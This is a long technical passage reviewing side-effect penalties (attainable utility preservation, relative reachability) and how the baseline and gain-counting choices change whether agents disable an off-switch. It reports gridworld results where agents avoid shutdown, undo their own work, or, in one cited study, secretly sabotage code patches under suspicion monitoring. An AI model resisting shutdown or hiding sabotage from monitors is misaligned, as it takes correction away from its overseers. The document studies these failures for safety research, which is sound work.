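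A penalty of 0.411 weakens the incentive to disable the switch, but whether it removes that incentive depends on the coefficient $\lambda$. Suppose the task rewards are also random numbers between 0 and 1, and the designer averages the penalty over many goals without scaling it. At $\lambda = 1$, the share of tasks for which disabling the switch is optimal then falls from 89% to 48%, and it falls to zero when $\lambda$ is above 2.4. Relative reachability at $\lambda = 1$ left the share at 79%.

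From the beginning, Turner meant the penalty to cover both gains and losses of power. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post in which Turner first proposed the method, divides actions that depart from doing nothing into those that narrow the range of outcomes an agent can attain and those that widen it. It calls the second kind instrumentally convergent, the usual term for steps that help with almost any goal. The formula penalizes both kinds because it uses an absolute value.

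### What the bound leaves open

The bound is a minimum, and an action's penalty can be much larger. Suppose doing nothing takes the agent through a one-way door into a wing with four rooms, and acting takes it through another one-way door into a different wing of the same size. The agent has the same POWER in either wing, so the minimum is zero. For a far-sighted agent, however, the expected penalty is 0.18 per goal, because each goal has its best room in one wing or the other. AUP thus deters some changes that leave the agent's overall power the same.

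A more serious problem for a safeguard is that the bound is an average over all the goals the designer might have drawn, while a real auxiliary set is a small sample. In the ten-state world, when the agent disables the switch, the attainable utility for a single random goal has about a one-in-six chance of changing by less than 0.1, which is under a quarter of the average change. The chance that it changes this little for all five goals in a set of five is about one in 7,500, so a handful of goals is enough in this world.

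That is because nearly every goal is easier to achieve if the agent stays on. Suppose instead that each auxiliary goal rewards a single state, and that some action lets the agent reach a tenth of all states for the first time. If five goals are drawn at random, there is a 59% chance that none of them rewards a newly reachable state, in which case the gain goes undetected. With thirty goals, the chance is 4%. A sample of goals is therefore best at detecting the broadest kinds of power, such as continued operation, and worst at detecting specialised ones. Turner's thesis bounds the error from sampling too few goals, which gives a designer some idea of how many to draw, provided they come from a distribution worth caring about.

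The derivation also uses optimal Q-values, whereas a learning agent has only estimates. It compares states one step apart, so it can understate a gain in power whose effects take longer to appear. This problem depends on the choice of baseline.

### SafeLife

All of the above concerns very small environments. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a much larger test environment, listed AUP among the promising approaches to side effects but said it needed more research before it could be applied to large, changing environments. A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP in SafeLife.

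SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid, creates or destroys cells next to it, and can upset a pattern just by coming near. SafeLife has billions of possible states. The researchers scored side effects by comparing patterns of green cells with how they would have developed without the agent. The task reward ignored green cells.

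Random rewards for billions of separate states would have been impossible to learn, so Turner and colleagues built the auxiliary goal differently. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps and collected observations. They then trained a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, to reduce each observation to a single number. This number became the auxiliary reward, and nobody chose what it should represent. Over the next million steps, a second network learned Q-values for this goal. For the remaining 3.9 million steps of a standard run, the agent trained on its task reward minus the AUP penalty, while $\lambda$ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. The formula had no SCALE term and divided the penalty by the number of auxiliary goals, which was one in the main experiment.

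The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), without a penalty.

| Task | What earns reward | Side effects as a share of PPO's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Grey cells in marked areas | 28% | Higher than PPO's |
| prune-still-easy | Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| append-still | Grey cells, with more green cells around | 63% | Lower |
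| append-spawn | Grey cells, while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

The penalty unexpectedly improved task reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that it acted as reward shaping, extra feedback that helps an agent learn its task faster, but they couldn't explain why a randomly generated goal would have this effect.

AUP's results on prune-still-easy and append-still were weaker. An agent with a cruder penalty, based on the number of cells that differed from their initial values, caused fewer side effects on both tasks but earned less task reward. The cruder penalty had an advantage here because little changes in these tasks unless the agent changes it, so the number of changed cells roughly measures the damage. In append-spawn, where yellow cells keep appearing on their own, the agent with this penalty wandered around and usually earned no reward. AUP also slowed the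 agent down on append-still, where episodes averaged about 780 steps, compared with 472 for PPO.

AUP was also sensitive to its settings. Side effects tended to increase with the number of different levels the agent trained on. When $\lambda$ ended at 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Performance also varied with the set of levels. In the main comparison, the researchers tested agents on their training levels, so those scores don't measure how well the caution carries over to new levels. In a separate test with a new level for every episode, however, one version of AUP significantly reduced side effects without reducing the task reward.

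Oddly, four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one. In the 2019 gridworlds, adding goals had reduced side effects, as expected from the sampling argument. Turner and colleagues do not explain this result. Estimation error may be the cause, since a network has to learn the Q-values for every goal, and the errors for each goal enter the penalty.

None of the scores in this experiment measures power. The SafeLife agents had no off-switch to disable and no other agents to dominate, and nobody tested how well they could have pursued a range of goals before and after acting. The paper concludes that AUP preserved optimal value for the "true" reward function, but it assumes that this function encodes our preferences about green cells, so undisturbed green cells count as preserved value by construction. The bound on POWER doesn't help either, because it averages over goals with independent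 rewards for each state, while SafeLife used one fixed goal that a network derived from the game's observations. Turner's thesis, which reprints the experiment, treats the connection between its results and POWER as a conjecture.

SafeLife shows that the penalty can reduce damage in a large and chaotic world without a list of things to avoid. The gridworlds with an off-switch offer better evidence on whether it would also restrain an agent with something to gain from power.

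### Replacing abilities with scores

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, a paper from May 2026 by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, adapts AUP for language-model agents. It keeps the sum of absolute differences from a baseline action but replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions $q_i$. A score might come from a smaller model, a hand-written safety rule or anything else that outputs a number. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

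$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i \left|\,q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\,\right|$$

where $U$ is its own estimate of how useful the action is and $a_0$ is a cautious default. Overman and Bayati drop the SCALE term because they adjust the coefficient as the agent works. After each action, the system observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and sets $\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated average loss and $\eta$ the step size. A harmful action raises the coefficient and a harmless one lowers it.

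The long-run average loss then provably stays at or below $\alpha$, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. The proof relies on the agent always taking the default action once the coefficient is high enough, which by assumption causes no loss. It also requires that, for each other action, at least one scorer rates that action differently from the default, since otherwise no coefficient could rule it out.

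The adjustable coefficient addresses a weakness of the original method, which gave the designer no principled way to choose $\lambda$. A gridworld in the appendix isolates the effect of this change, because the scores there are ordinary Q-values for eight auxiliary goals, each of which is to avoid harming one species. The number of animals rises and falls with the seasons. The agent earned a reward of 70 with the adjustable coefficient and 62 with a fixed one, while about 22.5% of its steps were harmful in both cases. With the adjustable coefficient, the rate of harm also varied far less between runs.

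However, replacing abilities with scores changes what the penalty means for power. In the paper's main experiment, a coding agent produced up to three patches for each of 300 software problems, and half the time it had secret instructions to put a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Ten weaker models rated how suspicious each patch looked, and the penalty was the total difference between those ratings and their ratings of the least thorough patch. With a target of 10%, the system chose a sabotaged patch in 9.7% of cases, compared with 55% when it ignored the ratings. It also solved fewer problems, 15.3% compared with 29%. Because the models rated only the code, their ratings did not measure what the agent could do afterwards. Without Q-values, POWER no longer sets a minimum for the penalty, so the penalty deters gains in power only if some scorer detects them.

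Calibration by trial and error is also poorly suited to a choice the agent makes only once. In the ten-state world, an agent that starts with $\lambda_0 = 0$ disables the switch on its first step. The loss then raises the coefficient, but no coefficient can restore the switch. When $\lambda_0 = 0$, the paper's bound on the average loss is above 1 at the first step, so it guarantees nothing there. Starting with a high coefficient would solve this, but the designer would have to know how high, which calibration was supposed to make unnecessary. Overman and Bayati accept that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend separate monitoring for them.

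### AUP as one safeguard among several

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a version of AUP as one part of a design for corrigible agents, meaning agents that accept correction and shutdown. The design combines five terms in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact (the AUP term), and doing the task. Nayebi bounds the task reward and sets the weights so that the reward can't outweigh a violation of the terms above it. This avoids a problem with ordinary AUP, where a large enough task reward outweighs any fixed penalty.

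The low-impact term takes a set of functions that score states directly, computes the agent's expected score before and after an action, and averages the absolute differences. Unlike AUP, it does not measure the best the agent could achieve from a state. Its no-op also leaves the world exactly as it is, so the term still counts changes that would have happened anyway.

In the ten-state world with random scores between 0 and 1, the term would assign the same expected penalty, 1/3, to moving from the start to a room or to "off", even though the two differ in POWER. Nayebi's design doesn't depend on this term to protect the switch, because deference and switch access have their own higher-priority terms. This separation seems sensible, but it means that the paper's theorems are no evidence that AUP by itself makes an agent accept shutdown. The theorems also haven't been tested on a trained agent.

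*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also borrows attainable values from attainable utility preservation. Its agent imagines the consequences of an action under several value functions and compares them with the consequences of doing nothing at that step. The penalty averages only the negative changes, so it discourages damage but not gains in ability.

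*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (November 2026) objects to AUP because it protects the agent's own options, as the future-task approach also does. It notes that both use an auxiliary reward to do this. Under its alternative, the agent may pursue its own objective only within a constraint against harming the people in its care. The objection applies to gains as well as losses, because AUP does not penalize an action that leaves the agent's own attainable utilities unchanged, however much the action changes what other people can do.

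## What the penalty compares with: the choice of baseline

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both measure a difference, so the designer has to choose a baseline to compare the agent's situation with. Depending on that choice, the same formula can make an agent more or less willing to accept shutdown.

Researchers mostly consider three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the state in which the agent began. The inaction baseline is the state that would exist now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline fits a different assumption about the world. The starting state suits a world that was already well arranged when the agent arrived. The inaction baseline suits one in which processes already under way will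 arrange things well if the agent leaves them alone. The stepwise baseline also allows those processes to adjust to the agent, as people adjust to a robot.

### Two sets of experiments

In the paper that introduced relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and deviation measure in four gridworlds. The deviation measures were relative reachability, attainable utility and unreachability, an older measure of how hard it is to return to the baseline state. They tested the two reachability measures with and without discounting. For relative reachability and attainable utility, they also compared penalizing only losses with penalizing all changes.

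The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every action in every state. They explored less and less over 9,000 episodes, then used what they had learned for another 1,000. A performance score, hidden from the agents, measured whether they did the task safely. The researchers averaged results over 20 random seeds and rescaled the score so that 1 meant the best behaviour and 0 meant the unsafe behaviour being tested.

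They also tried eight values of the coefficient $\beta$, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the best hidden score. This makes the penalties look better than they would in practice, since a real designer would have no such score to tune against. A failure is therefore more informative than a success, because it means none of the eight values worked.

Turner and colleagues compared seven agents in five gridworlds. Standard AUP used the stepwise baseline and counted all changes. Three variants each altered one feature: one used the starting state as its baseline, one used the inaction baseline, and one counted only decreases. The other three agents were relative reachability, a Q-learner with no penalty, and a "model-free" version of AUP. The Q-learner and model-free AUP learned from experience, while the other five agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. Turner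 and colleagues fixed the penalty coefficient at 0.67 for AUP and 0.2 for relative reachability. An agent earned 1 for completing its task, and its hidden score fell by 2 if it caused the side effect that the gridworld was designed to test.

The choice of baseline did not affect whether agents avoided ordinary damage. Every agent with a penalty avoided trapping the crate in Options and bumping into a person in Damage. In Krakovna and colleagues' Box world, relative reachability and attainable utility succeeded with all three baselines, and unreachability failed with all three. The baseline mattered in worlds where something changed without the agent causing it.

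### Comparing with the starting state

A starting-state baseline is easy to compute, and it works well if the agent is the only source of change. Otherwise the penalty also covers changes the agent didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. The agent can then lower its penalty by interfering to prevent those changes.

In Krakovna and colleagues' version of Sushi, the agent could reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it took the dish off the conveyor belt, so even a small penalty could change its choice. With no penalty, it usually left the dish alone and scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, it took the dish and scored 0 under both relative reachability and attainable utility. With either of the other baselines, it scored close to 1 under every penalty. Whether the penalty counted gains made little difference.

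The agent with the unreachability penalty left the dish alone even with the starting-state baseline, but only because it could never get back to the starting state, as with the reversibility reward. The blog post *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* describes this as avoiding interference "arguably, for the wrong reason".

Turner and colleagues found the same problem in their Interference world, where a pallet moves towards a person and the agent should let it arrive. Of the seven agents, only AUP with the starting-state baseline blocked the pallet.

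Shutdown is also a change that happens by default and removes options. In the ten-state world, shutdown makes nine of the ten states unreachable, while disabling the switch makes two unreachable. The undiscounted relative reachability penalty is therefore 0.9 at every step while the agent is off, and 0.2 at every step while it is in a room after disabling the switch. This gives the agent a reason to disable the switch even when it has no task.

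AUP penalises gains as well as losses, but this doesn't help when the baseline is the starting state. The agent could already choose between "off" and every room from there, so it can't gain long-run ability relative to that state. If attainable utility is measured as average reward per step, a very far-sighted agent with random auxiliary goals gets an AUP penalty of 0.4 for being off and about 0.01 for being in a room.

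Agents with this baseline left the switch alone in Krakovna and colleagues' off-switch gridworld, but shutdown there ended both the episode and the penalties. In the ten-state world, an agent continues to incur the penalty while it is off.

The penalty can also use the agent's current state as the baseline. One advantage is that if a car can either brake or hit a pedestrian, hitting the pedestrian is plainly the bigger change from the present. Turner somewhat likes the idea but has warned that it creates strong incentives to avoid shutdown. An agent that is on, and could stay on, loses a great deal of ability if it lets someone switch it off. When the ten-state agent makes its choice, the current state is the starting state, so the relative reachability figures are again 0.9 and 0.2.

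### Comparing with never having acted

An inaction baseline includes whatever would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to save the sushi or prevent its own shutdown.

The table shows how much this changes the incentive. It gives the penalty per step and the share of tasks for which disabling the switch is optimal. The agent is very far-sighted, the coefficient is 1, and task rewards are drawn at random between 0 and 1. Without a penalty, the share is 89%.

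| Baseline | Penalty | While off | While in a room | Share of tasks that favour disabling the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Relative reachability | 0.9 | 0.2 | Over 99.99% |
| Starting state | AUP | 0.4 | 0.01 | 99.9% |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | 0 | 0.1 | 79% |
| Inaction | AUP | 0 | 0.41 | 48% |

The choice of baseline affects the incentive to seek power more than the choice between the two penalties does. Both penalties make this already strong incentive almost universal when the baseline is the starting state, but weaken it when the baseline is inaction.

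"Inaction" can mean two things. Krakovna and colleagues use a policy that takes the no-op at every step. They note that Armstrong and Levinstein, in an earlier proposal, meant a world in which nobody switched the agent on. These baselines can differ because an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings, as *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* observes. For example, people may walk around an idle robot.

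The inaction baseline creates a different problem, called offsetting, where the agent stops the penalty by undoing its work, even if that work was the point of the task. It can do this because the penalty lasts only as long as the agent's situation differs from what it would have been if the agent had done nothing, a difference that grows as the agent works.

Krakovna and colleagues tested for offsetting in another world called Vase, where the vase is on a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. In each 20-step episode, the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. The vase is whole after the rescue, but it breaks in the inaction baseline. Agents with several of the penalties collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

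With the inaction baseline, all the penalties that counted gains led to offsetting, as did discounted unreachability and discounted relative reachability. Undiscounted relative reachability that counted only losses did not, because an agent that has rescued the vase can still put it back, so it has lost no states and has no penalty to remove. Attainable utility that counted only losses sometimes avoided offsetting, which the researchers thought was probably a convergence problem in training. No penalty led to offsetting with the stepwise baseline.

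Turner and colleagues found the same result in their Offset world, which has a similar vase. Relative reachability and the inaction variant of AUP, the two agents with an inaction baseline, saved the vase and then put it back. The other five agents left it safe.

### Comparing with skipping the last action

The stepwise baseline removes offsetting because the agent incurs the penalty for each action only once, at the same time as any reward. At the next step, the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so the agent incurs no penalty for leaving it alone, and destroying it would count as a new change.

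However, many effects take more than one step to appear. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole at the next step, so comparing only the next states misses the damage. When the vase later breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the baseline also includes the broken vase.

Turner and colleagues show how the same problem affects an off-switch. In their example, the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. There is one auxiliary goal, which rewards the agent with 1 for every step it is on. Disabling the switch at the first step makes this goal worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. The alternative is to do nothing for one step and then act optimally for the goal, which means disabling the switch at the second step. The paper values this alternative at $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the penalty is

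$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 1$$

The penalty would be $1/(1-\gamma)$ if it compared disabling the switch with actual shutdown, which is worth 0. At the paper's default $\gamma$ of 0.996, that is 250. The actual penalty may fall even further short of this, because under the reward function as the paper defines it, an agent that waits one step is still on throughout, which would make the penalty 0 instead of 1.

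The ten-state world has the same weakness if the agent gets two steps to disable the switch. The AUP penalty for disabling it at the second step is 0.41, as before. The penalty at the first step is only 0.011, because an agent that does nothing then can still choose any of the rooms. Acting early makes the penalty 37 times smaller, the opposite of what a designer would want.

The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*. A model of the world predicts what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing for several steps, and what would happen if it did nothing throughout. The penalty compares the two outcomes. In the shutdown example, the agent is on in the first prediction and off in the second, so the large penalty returns. In the two-step version of the ten-state world, the penalty for acting early rises from 0.011 to 0.41.

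Turner and colleagues' planning agents extended their rollouts to the ninth time step. The exact length didn't affect the results as long as the rollout covered the relevant events. The model-free agent made only the one-step comparison, and it disabled its off-switch.

Krakovna and colleagues object that a comparison at a single future step ignores everything that happens later. Their version takes a weighted average over the whole rollout:

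$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V_x\!\left(s^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $s^{(k)}$ is the state after $k$ steps of doing nothing from $s$, and $V_x$ is the ability that the penalty measures, such as the reachability of state $x$. The penalty compares the two averages. With $\gamma = 0.9$ in this formula, disabling the switch early in the two-step ten-state world incurs a penalty of 0.37. This is slightly below 0.41 because the moment before shutdown still has a tenth of the weight.

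*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* points out that rollouts assume the agent does nothing after the action in question, so an agent that considers jumping can't take into account that it would also prepare to land. The paper suggests that rollouts follow a different policy, such as the agent's current one.

### The open door

In their later paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues describe a delayed effect that rollouts don't handle well. An agent in a house has to go to the store, so it opens the front door. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase.

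With the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs the penalty as soon as it opens the door, because the rollout predicts that the vase will break. Closing the door afterwards doesn't cancel that penalty. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the agent incurs no further penalty for leaving the door open and has no reason to close it. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with one in which the agent stayed in the house and the vase didn't break, so the agent can avoid a lasting penalty by closing the door.

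For this reason, the later paper recommends comparing with inaction since the start. This is a change of position, because Krakovna, Orseau and others had earlier recommended the stepwise baseline. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the original argument for the stepwise baseline.

The disagreement is about whether an agent should undo its own effects, which is called offsetting. Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt are both offsetting. We want the agent to close the door because opening it was only a means to the task. Saving the vase was the task itself, so we don't want the agent to put it back. Neither baseline distinguishes between these cases. The inaction baseline allows both kinds of offsetting, and the stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both.

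A temporary gain in power resembles the open door. Suppose the ten-state agent can turn itself off from any room, and it has disabled its off-switch and finished its task. Under AUP with the inaction baseline, it receives a penalty of 0.4 for every step it stays on and none once it is off, so it has a reason to give up the power it took. With the stepwise baseline, staying on is now the default and has no penalty, while turning itself off has a penalty of 0.4 under AUP and 0.8 under relative reachability.

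Turner and colleagues intend some of this, because they want an agent that accepts shutdown but has no incentive to shut itself down. But with the stepwise baseline, a gain in power becomes part of the baseline one step after the agent makes it. If the penalty fails to deter the gain, it will later discourage the agent from reversing it.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest keeping the inaction baseline and changing the task reward. If the agent gets a reward for every step in which the vase is safe, instead of a single reward for the rescue, it has a reason not to put the vase back. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* makes three objections:

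- States in which the task is complete can still include side effects, and a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent ignore them.
- Many tasks have no distinct point of completion.
- The agent now has a new reason to prevent shutdown, because its reward continues after the task is done.

The last objection is serious for an agent with an off-switch. An agent that gets a reward of 1 once loses no task reward by being off afterwards, but if it gets the reward at every step, shutdown would end that reward. A designer could try to avoid this loss by continuing to count the reward while the agent is off, provided the vase is still safe. This only works if the agent's objective still covers what happens after its shutdown.

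Krakovna has also suggested restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward, if such rewards are rare. The new baseline would then include the rescued vase and any power the agent had gained by then.

*Low impact agency* considers a compromise in which the agent plans for a fixed number of steps and the penalty compares the result with that of doing nothing for the same period. The agent would have a reason to close the door on its way to the store, but no reason to reverse something it did years ago, which could harm people who had come to rely on it. The penalty would not cover effects that appear after the fixed period. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* proposes using a causal graph to identify the consequences of completing the task, so that the agent may undo any other effects. This requires a goal state and a causal graph, and the paper leaves tasks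 without a distinct goal as an open problem.

### When a small action changes everything

Comparing with inaction also assumes that a small action has a small effect. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* notes that many real environments are chaotic, so even ordinary movement may eventually change the weather. Almost any action then produces a future very different from the baseline and incurs a large penalty. A high penalty coefficient makes the agent do nothing, while a low one may allow serious damage. The problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting, because they foresee more of the differences.

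The paper suggests comparing probabilities instead of single histories, so that the penalty measures how much the agent changes the chance of each outcome, averaged over disturbances it didn't cause. This would stop the penalty from counting ordinary variation in the weather as the agent's effect, but the penalty can then miss effects the agent does cause. In the earlier example of a person who knocks over a vase 10% of the time, an agent that kept the person out and broke the vase itself 10% of the time would leave the chance of a broken vase unchanged.

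### When doing nothing is dangerous

Some agents cause harm by doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where a no-op at any moment would by default result in a crash. A stepwise baseline doesn't penalize this agent for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* points out that the inaction baseline can have the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver when the car is already moving.

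A better baseline would be to follow the road, but Krakovna and colleagues admit that such a policy is hard to define without referring to the task. Researchers also disagree about what the baseline is for. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* argues that it should represent a safe policy. In the future-task paper, Krakovna and colleagues say that it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because its purpose is to filter out effects the agent didn't cause. Their view makes sense for a robot watching someone eat sushi, but less sense for an agent already driving a car, because doing nothing would then cause the crash.

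Work outside this debate also leaves the choice of baseline to the designer. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) defines harm relative to a default action or policy, which need not be inaction, and gives no general method for choosing it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* lets the baseline action differ from state to state. It could be the action that scores lowest on a known measure of harm, the one on which the overseers' evaluations vary least, or inaction.

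An active default can bring back the incentive to avoid shutdown. Suppose the designer of the ten-state agent makes continuing to work the default, and the agent can do this only by disabling the switch. The baseline state is then a room. An agent that lets itself be shut down loses access to all eight rooms, so its relative reachability penalty is 0.8, while one that disables the switch receives no penalty. A default policy for a car therefore has to include following the road and stopping when someone tells it to.

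## Penalising losses only or all changes: the off-switch experiments

If the baseline is inaction and an inactive agent would be shut down, staying on counts as a gain in ability. A decrease-only penalty ignores that gain, while an absolute-change penalty penalises it as much as a loss of the same size. Relative reachability normally uses the first kind of penalty and AUP the second, so an effect of penalising gains can easily be mistaken for an effect of measuring attainable utility.

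### One formula with two settings

Krakovna and colleagues write both penalties in one general form:

$$d(s; s') = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s') - V_x(s)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the agent's state, $s'$ is the baseline state, $V_x$ is one of the agent's abilities and $w_x$ is its weight. Each $V_x$ is an ability to reach a particular state in relative reachability, or to pursue a particular auxiliary goal in AUP. The function $f$ converts the difference into a penalty. If $f(d) = \max(d, 0)$, only losses count, and if $f(d) = |d|$, all changes count.

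The paper calls the choice of $f$ "orthogonal" to the other choices, so a designer can penalise gains in reachability or ignore gains in attainable utility. On AXRP, Krakovna made the same point about the baseline, saying that AUP could be used with a different one.

The table shows the results for all four combinations in the ten-state world with an inaction baseline. As before, the agent is very far-sighted, task rewards and auxiliary rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, and reachability is undiscounted. The third column gives the penalty per step for being in a room, and the fourth gives the share of tasks that favour disabling the switch when the coefficient is 1. The last column gives the coefficient above which no task with rewards between 0 and 1 favours disabling the switch.

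| Ability | Changes counted | Penalty | Share of tasks | Coefficient needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Losses only | 0.1 | 79% | 10 |
| Reachability | All | 0.9 | 3% | 1.1 |
| Attainable utility | Losses only | 0.011 | 88% | 90 |
| Attainable utility | All | 0.411 | 48% | 2.4 |

A decrease-only reachability penalty counts only the loss of "off", while an absolute-change penalty also counts the eight rooms that become reachable. Attainable utility falls for only one random goal in nine and rises by an average of 0.45 for the other eight.

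Counting gains multiplies the reachability penalty by 9 and the attainable utility penalty by 37. Reachability gives the larger penalty in this world whether or not gains are counted. Ordinary AUP still deters the agent more than ordinary relative reachability does, but only because it counts gains.

The gap widens in a larger world. With a thousand rooms, the decrease-only penalties fall to about 0.001 for reachability and one millionth for attainable utility. The absolute-change penalties rise to 0.999 and 0.499. The gap also widens if the agent can turn itself off from any room, because it then loses nothing by disabling the switch. Both decrease-only penalties fall to 0, while the absolute-change penalties stay at 0.8 and 0.4.

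An agent may be unsure whether anyone will turn it off. Suppose that if it does nothing, it goes to "off" with probability $p$ and otherwise enters a room. If the penalty compares expected abilities, every penalty in the table is multiplied by $p$. The expected gain in task reward from disabling the switch is also multiplied by $p$, so the coefficient needed to deter the agent stays the same.

### Why AUP counts gains

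Turner and colleagues argue for penalising gains as well as losses, though they admit this seems confusing at first, since nobody minds if an agent becomes better at the correct goal. In their view, an agent can be corrected only if it can still pursue the right goal and people can still give it that goal. A decrease-only penalty protects the agent's abilities, but an agent that hides from its designers keeps all of those abilities and can no longer be corrected.

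### What the agents did

Turner and colleagues built a gridworld called Correction to test this. At each step the agent can move one square or do nothing. It disables the off-switch by touching it, and if it hasn't done so within two steps, the episode ends. A yellow indicator appears one step before shutdown and turns red at shutdown.

The agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch. If it does both, its hidden score is −1. If it lets itself be shut down, its score is 0, so the best it can do is leave the task unfinished.

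Krakovna and colleagues used the same gridworld, which they called Survival Incentive. The table shows both studies' results, with a dash for any combination a study did not report.

| Measure | Baseline | Changes counted | Krakovna and colleagues | Turner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Losses only | Disabled | Disabled |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | All | Left alone | – |
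| Attainable utility | Inaction | Losses only | Disabled | – |
| Attainable utility | Inaction | All | Left alone | Left alone |
| Attainable utility | Stepwise, with rollouts | Losses only | – | Disabled |
| Attainable utility | Stepwise, with rollouts | All | – | Left alone |
| Attainable utility | Stepwise, one step only | All | – | Disabled |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | Either | Left alone | – |
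| Attainable utility | Starting state | Losses only | Left alone | – |
| Attainable utility | Starting state | All | Left alone | Disabled |
| Unreachability | Inaction or starting state | – | Left alone | – |
| No penalty | – | – | – | Disabled |

Krakovna and colleagues got the same relative reachability results with and without discounting. They had no results for the stepwise baseline because their method of computing rollouts assumed a deterministic world, and this gridworld isn't deterministic.

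Turner and colleagues compared standard AUP with a decrease-only variant, which penalises only decreases in the auxiliary Q-values. The two agents had the same baseline, auxiliary goals and coefficient. Both got the best result in four of the five gridworlds, but in the fifth the decrease-only variant disabled the off-switch, while standard AUP left it alone. Turner and colleagues explain that avoiding shutdown doesn't decrease the auxiliary Q-values, so the decrease-only variant doesn't penalise it.

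Relative reachability's failure in the same study is harder to interpret on its own, because that agent not only ignored gains but also differed from AUP in its baseline, auxiliary goals and coefficient. Krakovna and colleagues compared penalties for losses only and for all changes, using the inaction baseline for both. Their relative reachability agent disabled the switch when penalised only for losses and left it alone when penalised for all changes, and their attainable utility agent did the same. The result therefore depended on whether the penalty counted gains, not on whether it measured reachability or attainable utility.

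Krakovna had predicted this split when proposing such a study, and later described the broad agreement between two separate implementations as encouraging.

The decrease-only agents failed at every coefficient Krakovna and colleagues tried, up to 300. At that setting, the ten-state penalty of 0.1 would be 30 per step, which suggests that the penalty in the gridworld was zero or very close to it. One possible reason is that shutdown ended the episode, so the agent may have had no "off" state to lose access to, but this is conjecture.

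Counting gains was not enough for the model-free version of AUP, because its one-step comparison missed most of the gain.

Unreachability also passed, perhaps because it penalises irreversible changes more heavily than ordinary relative reachability does. In the ten-state world, an agent in a room can never get back to "off", so with an inaction baseline its unreachability penalty is the maximum of 1, compared with 0.1 under relative reachability.

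### Where the two studies disagree

With the starting-state baseline, all of Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the switch alone, while Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest that their agents passed "probably because this is an irreversible action". Disabling the switch makes the starting state unreachable, which counts as a loss. Turner and colleagues attribute their agent's failure to delayed effects, as with model-free AUP. The attainable utilities at the start already include any benefit that disabling the switch would bring to an auxiliary goal, so disabling it changes them very little.

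These explanations are compatible, but they don't show why one effect dominated in each study. Two differences between the experiments might be the reason, though neither paper tests this.

One difference between the experiments is how they treat shutdown. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiment, the penalties stopped when the episode ended. Turner and colleagues' planning agents predicted events up to the ninth time step, so shutdown could count as a large loss of ability. In the ten-state world, this difference is enough to reverse the incentive, because disabling the switch lowers the agent's relative reachability penalty if penalties continue while the agent is off, but raises it if they end at shutdown.

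The choice of coefficient may also have mattered. An agent gets the best hidden score in this gridworld by abandoning its task. Krakovna and colleagues chose the coefficient that scored best, which would favour one high enough to make the agent give up. Turner and colleagues used 0.67, but report that their starting-state agent did leave the switch alone at coefficients above 1. Reaching the goal is no longer worthwhile for an AUP agent at those settings, so the agent may have left the switch alone only because it had given up on its task.

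Whether a penalty counts gains can't explain the disagreement, because Krakovna and colleagues' agents with a starting-state baseline passed both when the penalty counted only losses and when it counted all changes. In the ten-state world, the two penalties are identical with this baseline, because the agent can reach every state from the start and so has no options to gain.

### When interruption traps the agent

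Krakovna and colleagues note that the split between decrease-only and absolute-change penalties does not appear in Safe Interruptibility, an older off-switch gridworld in which an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues. They do not report which agents disabled the switch there or explain why the result differs.

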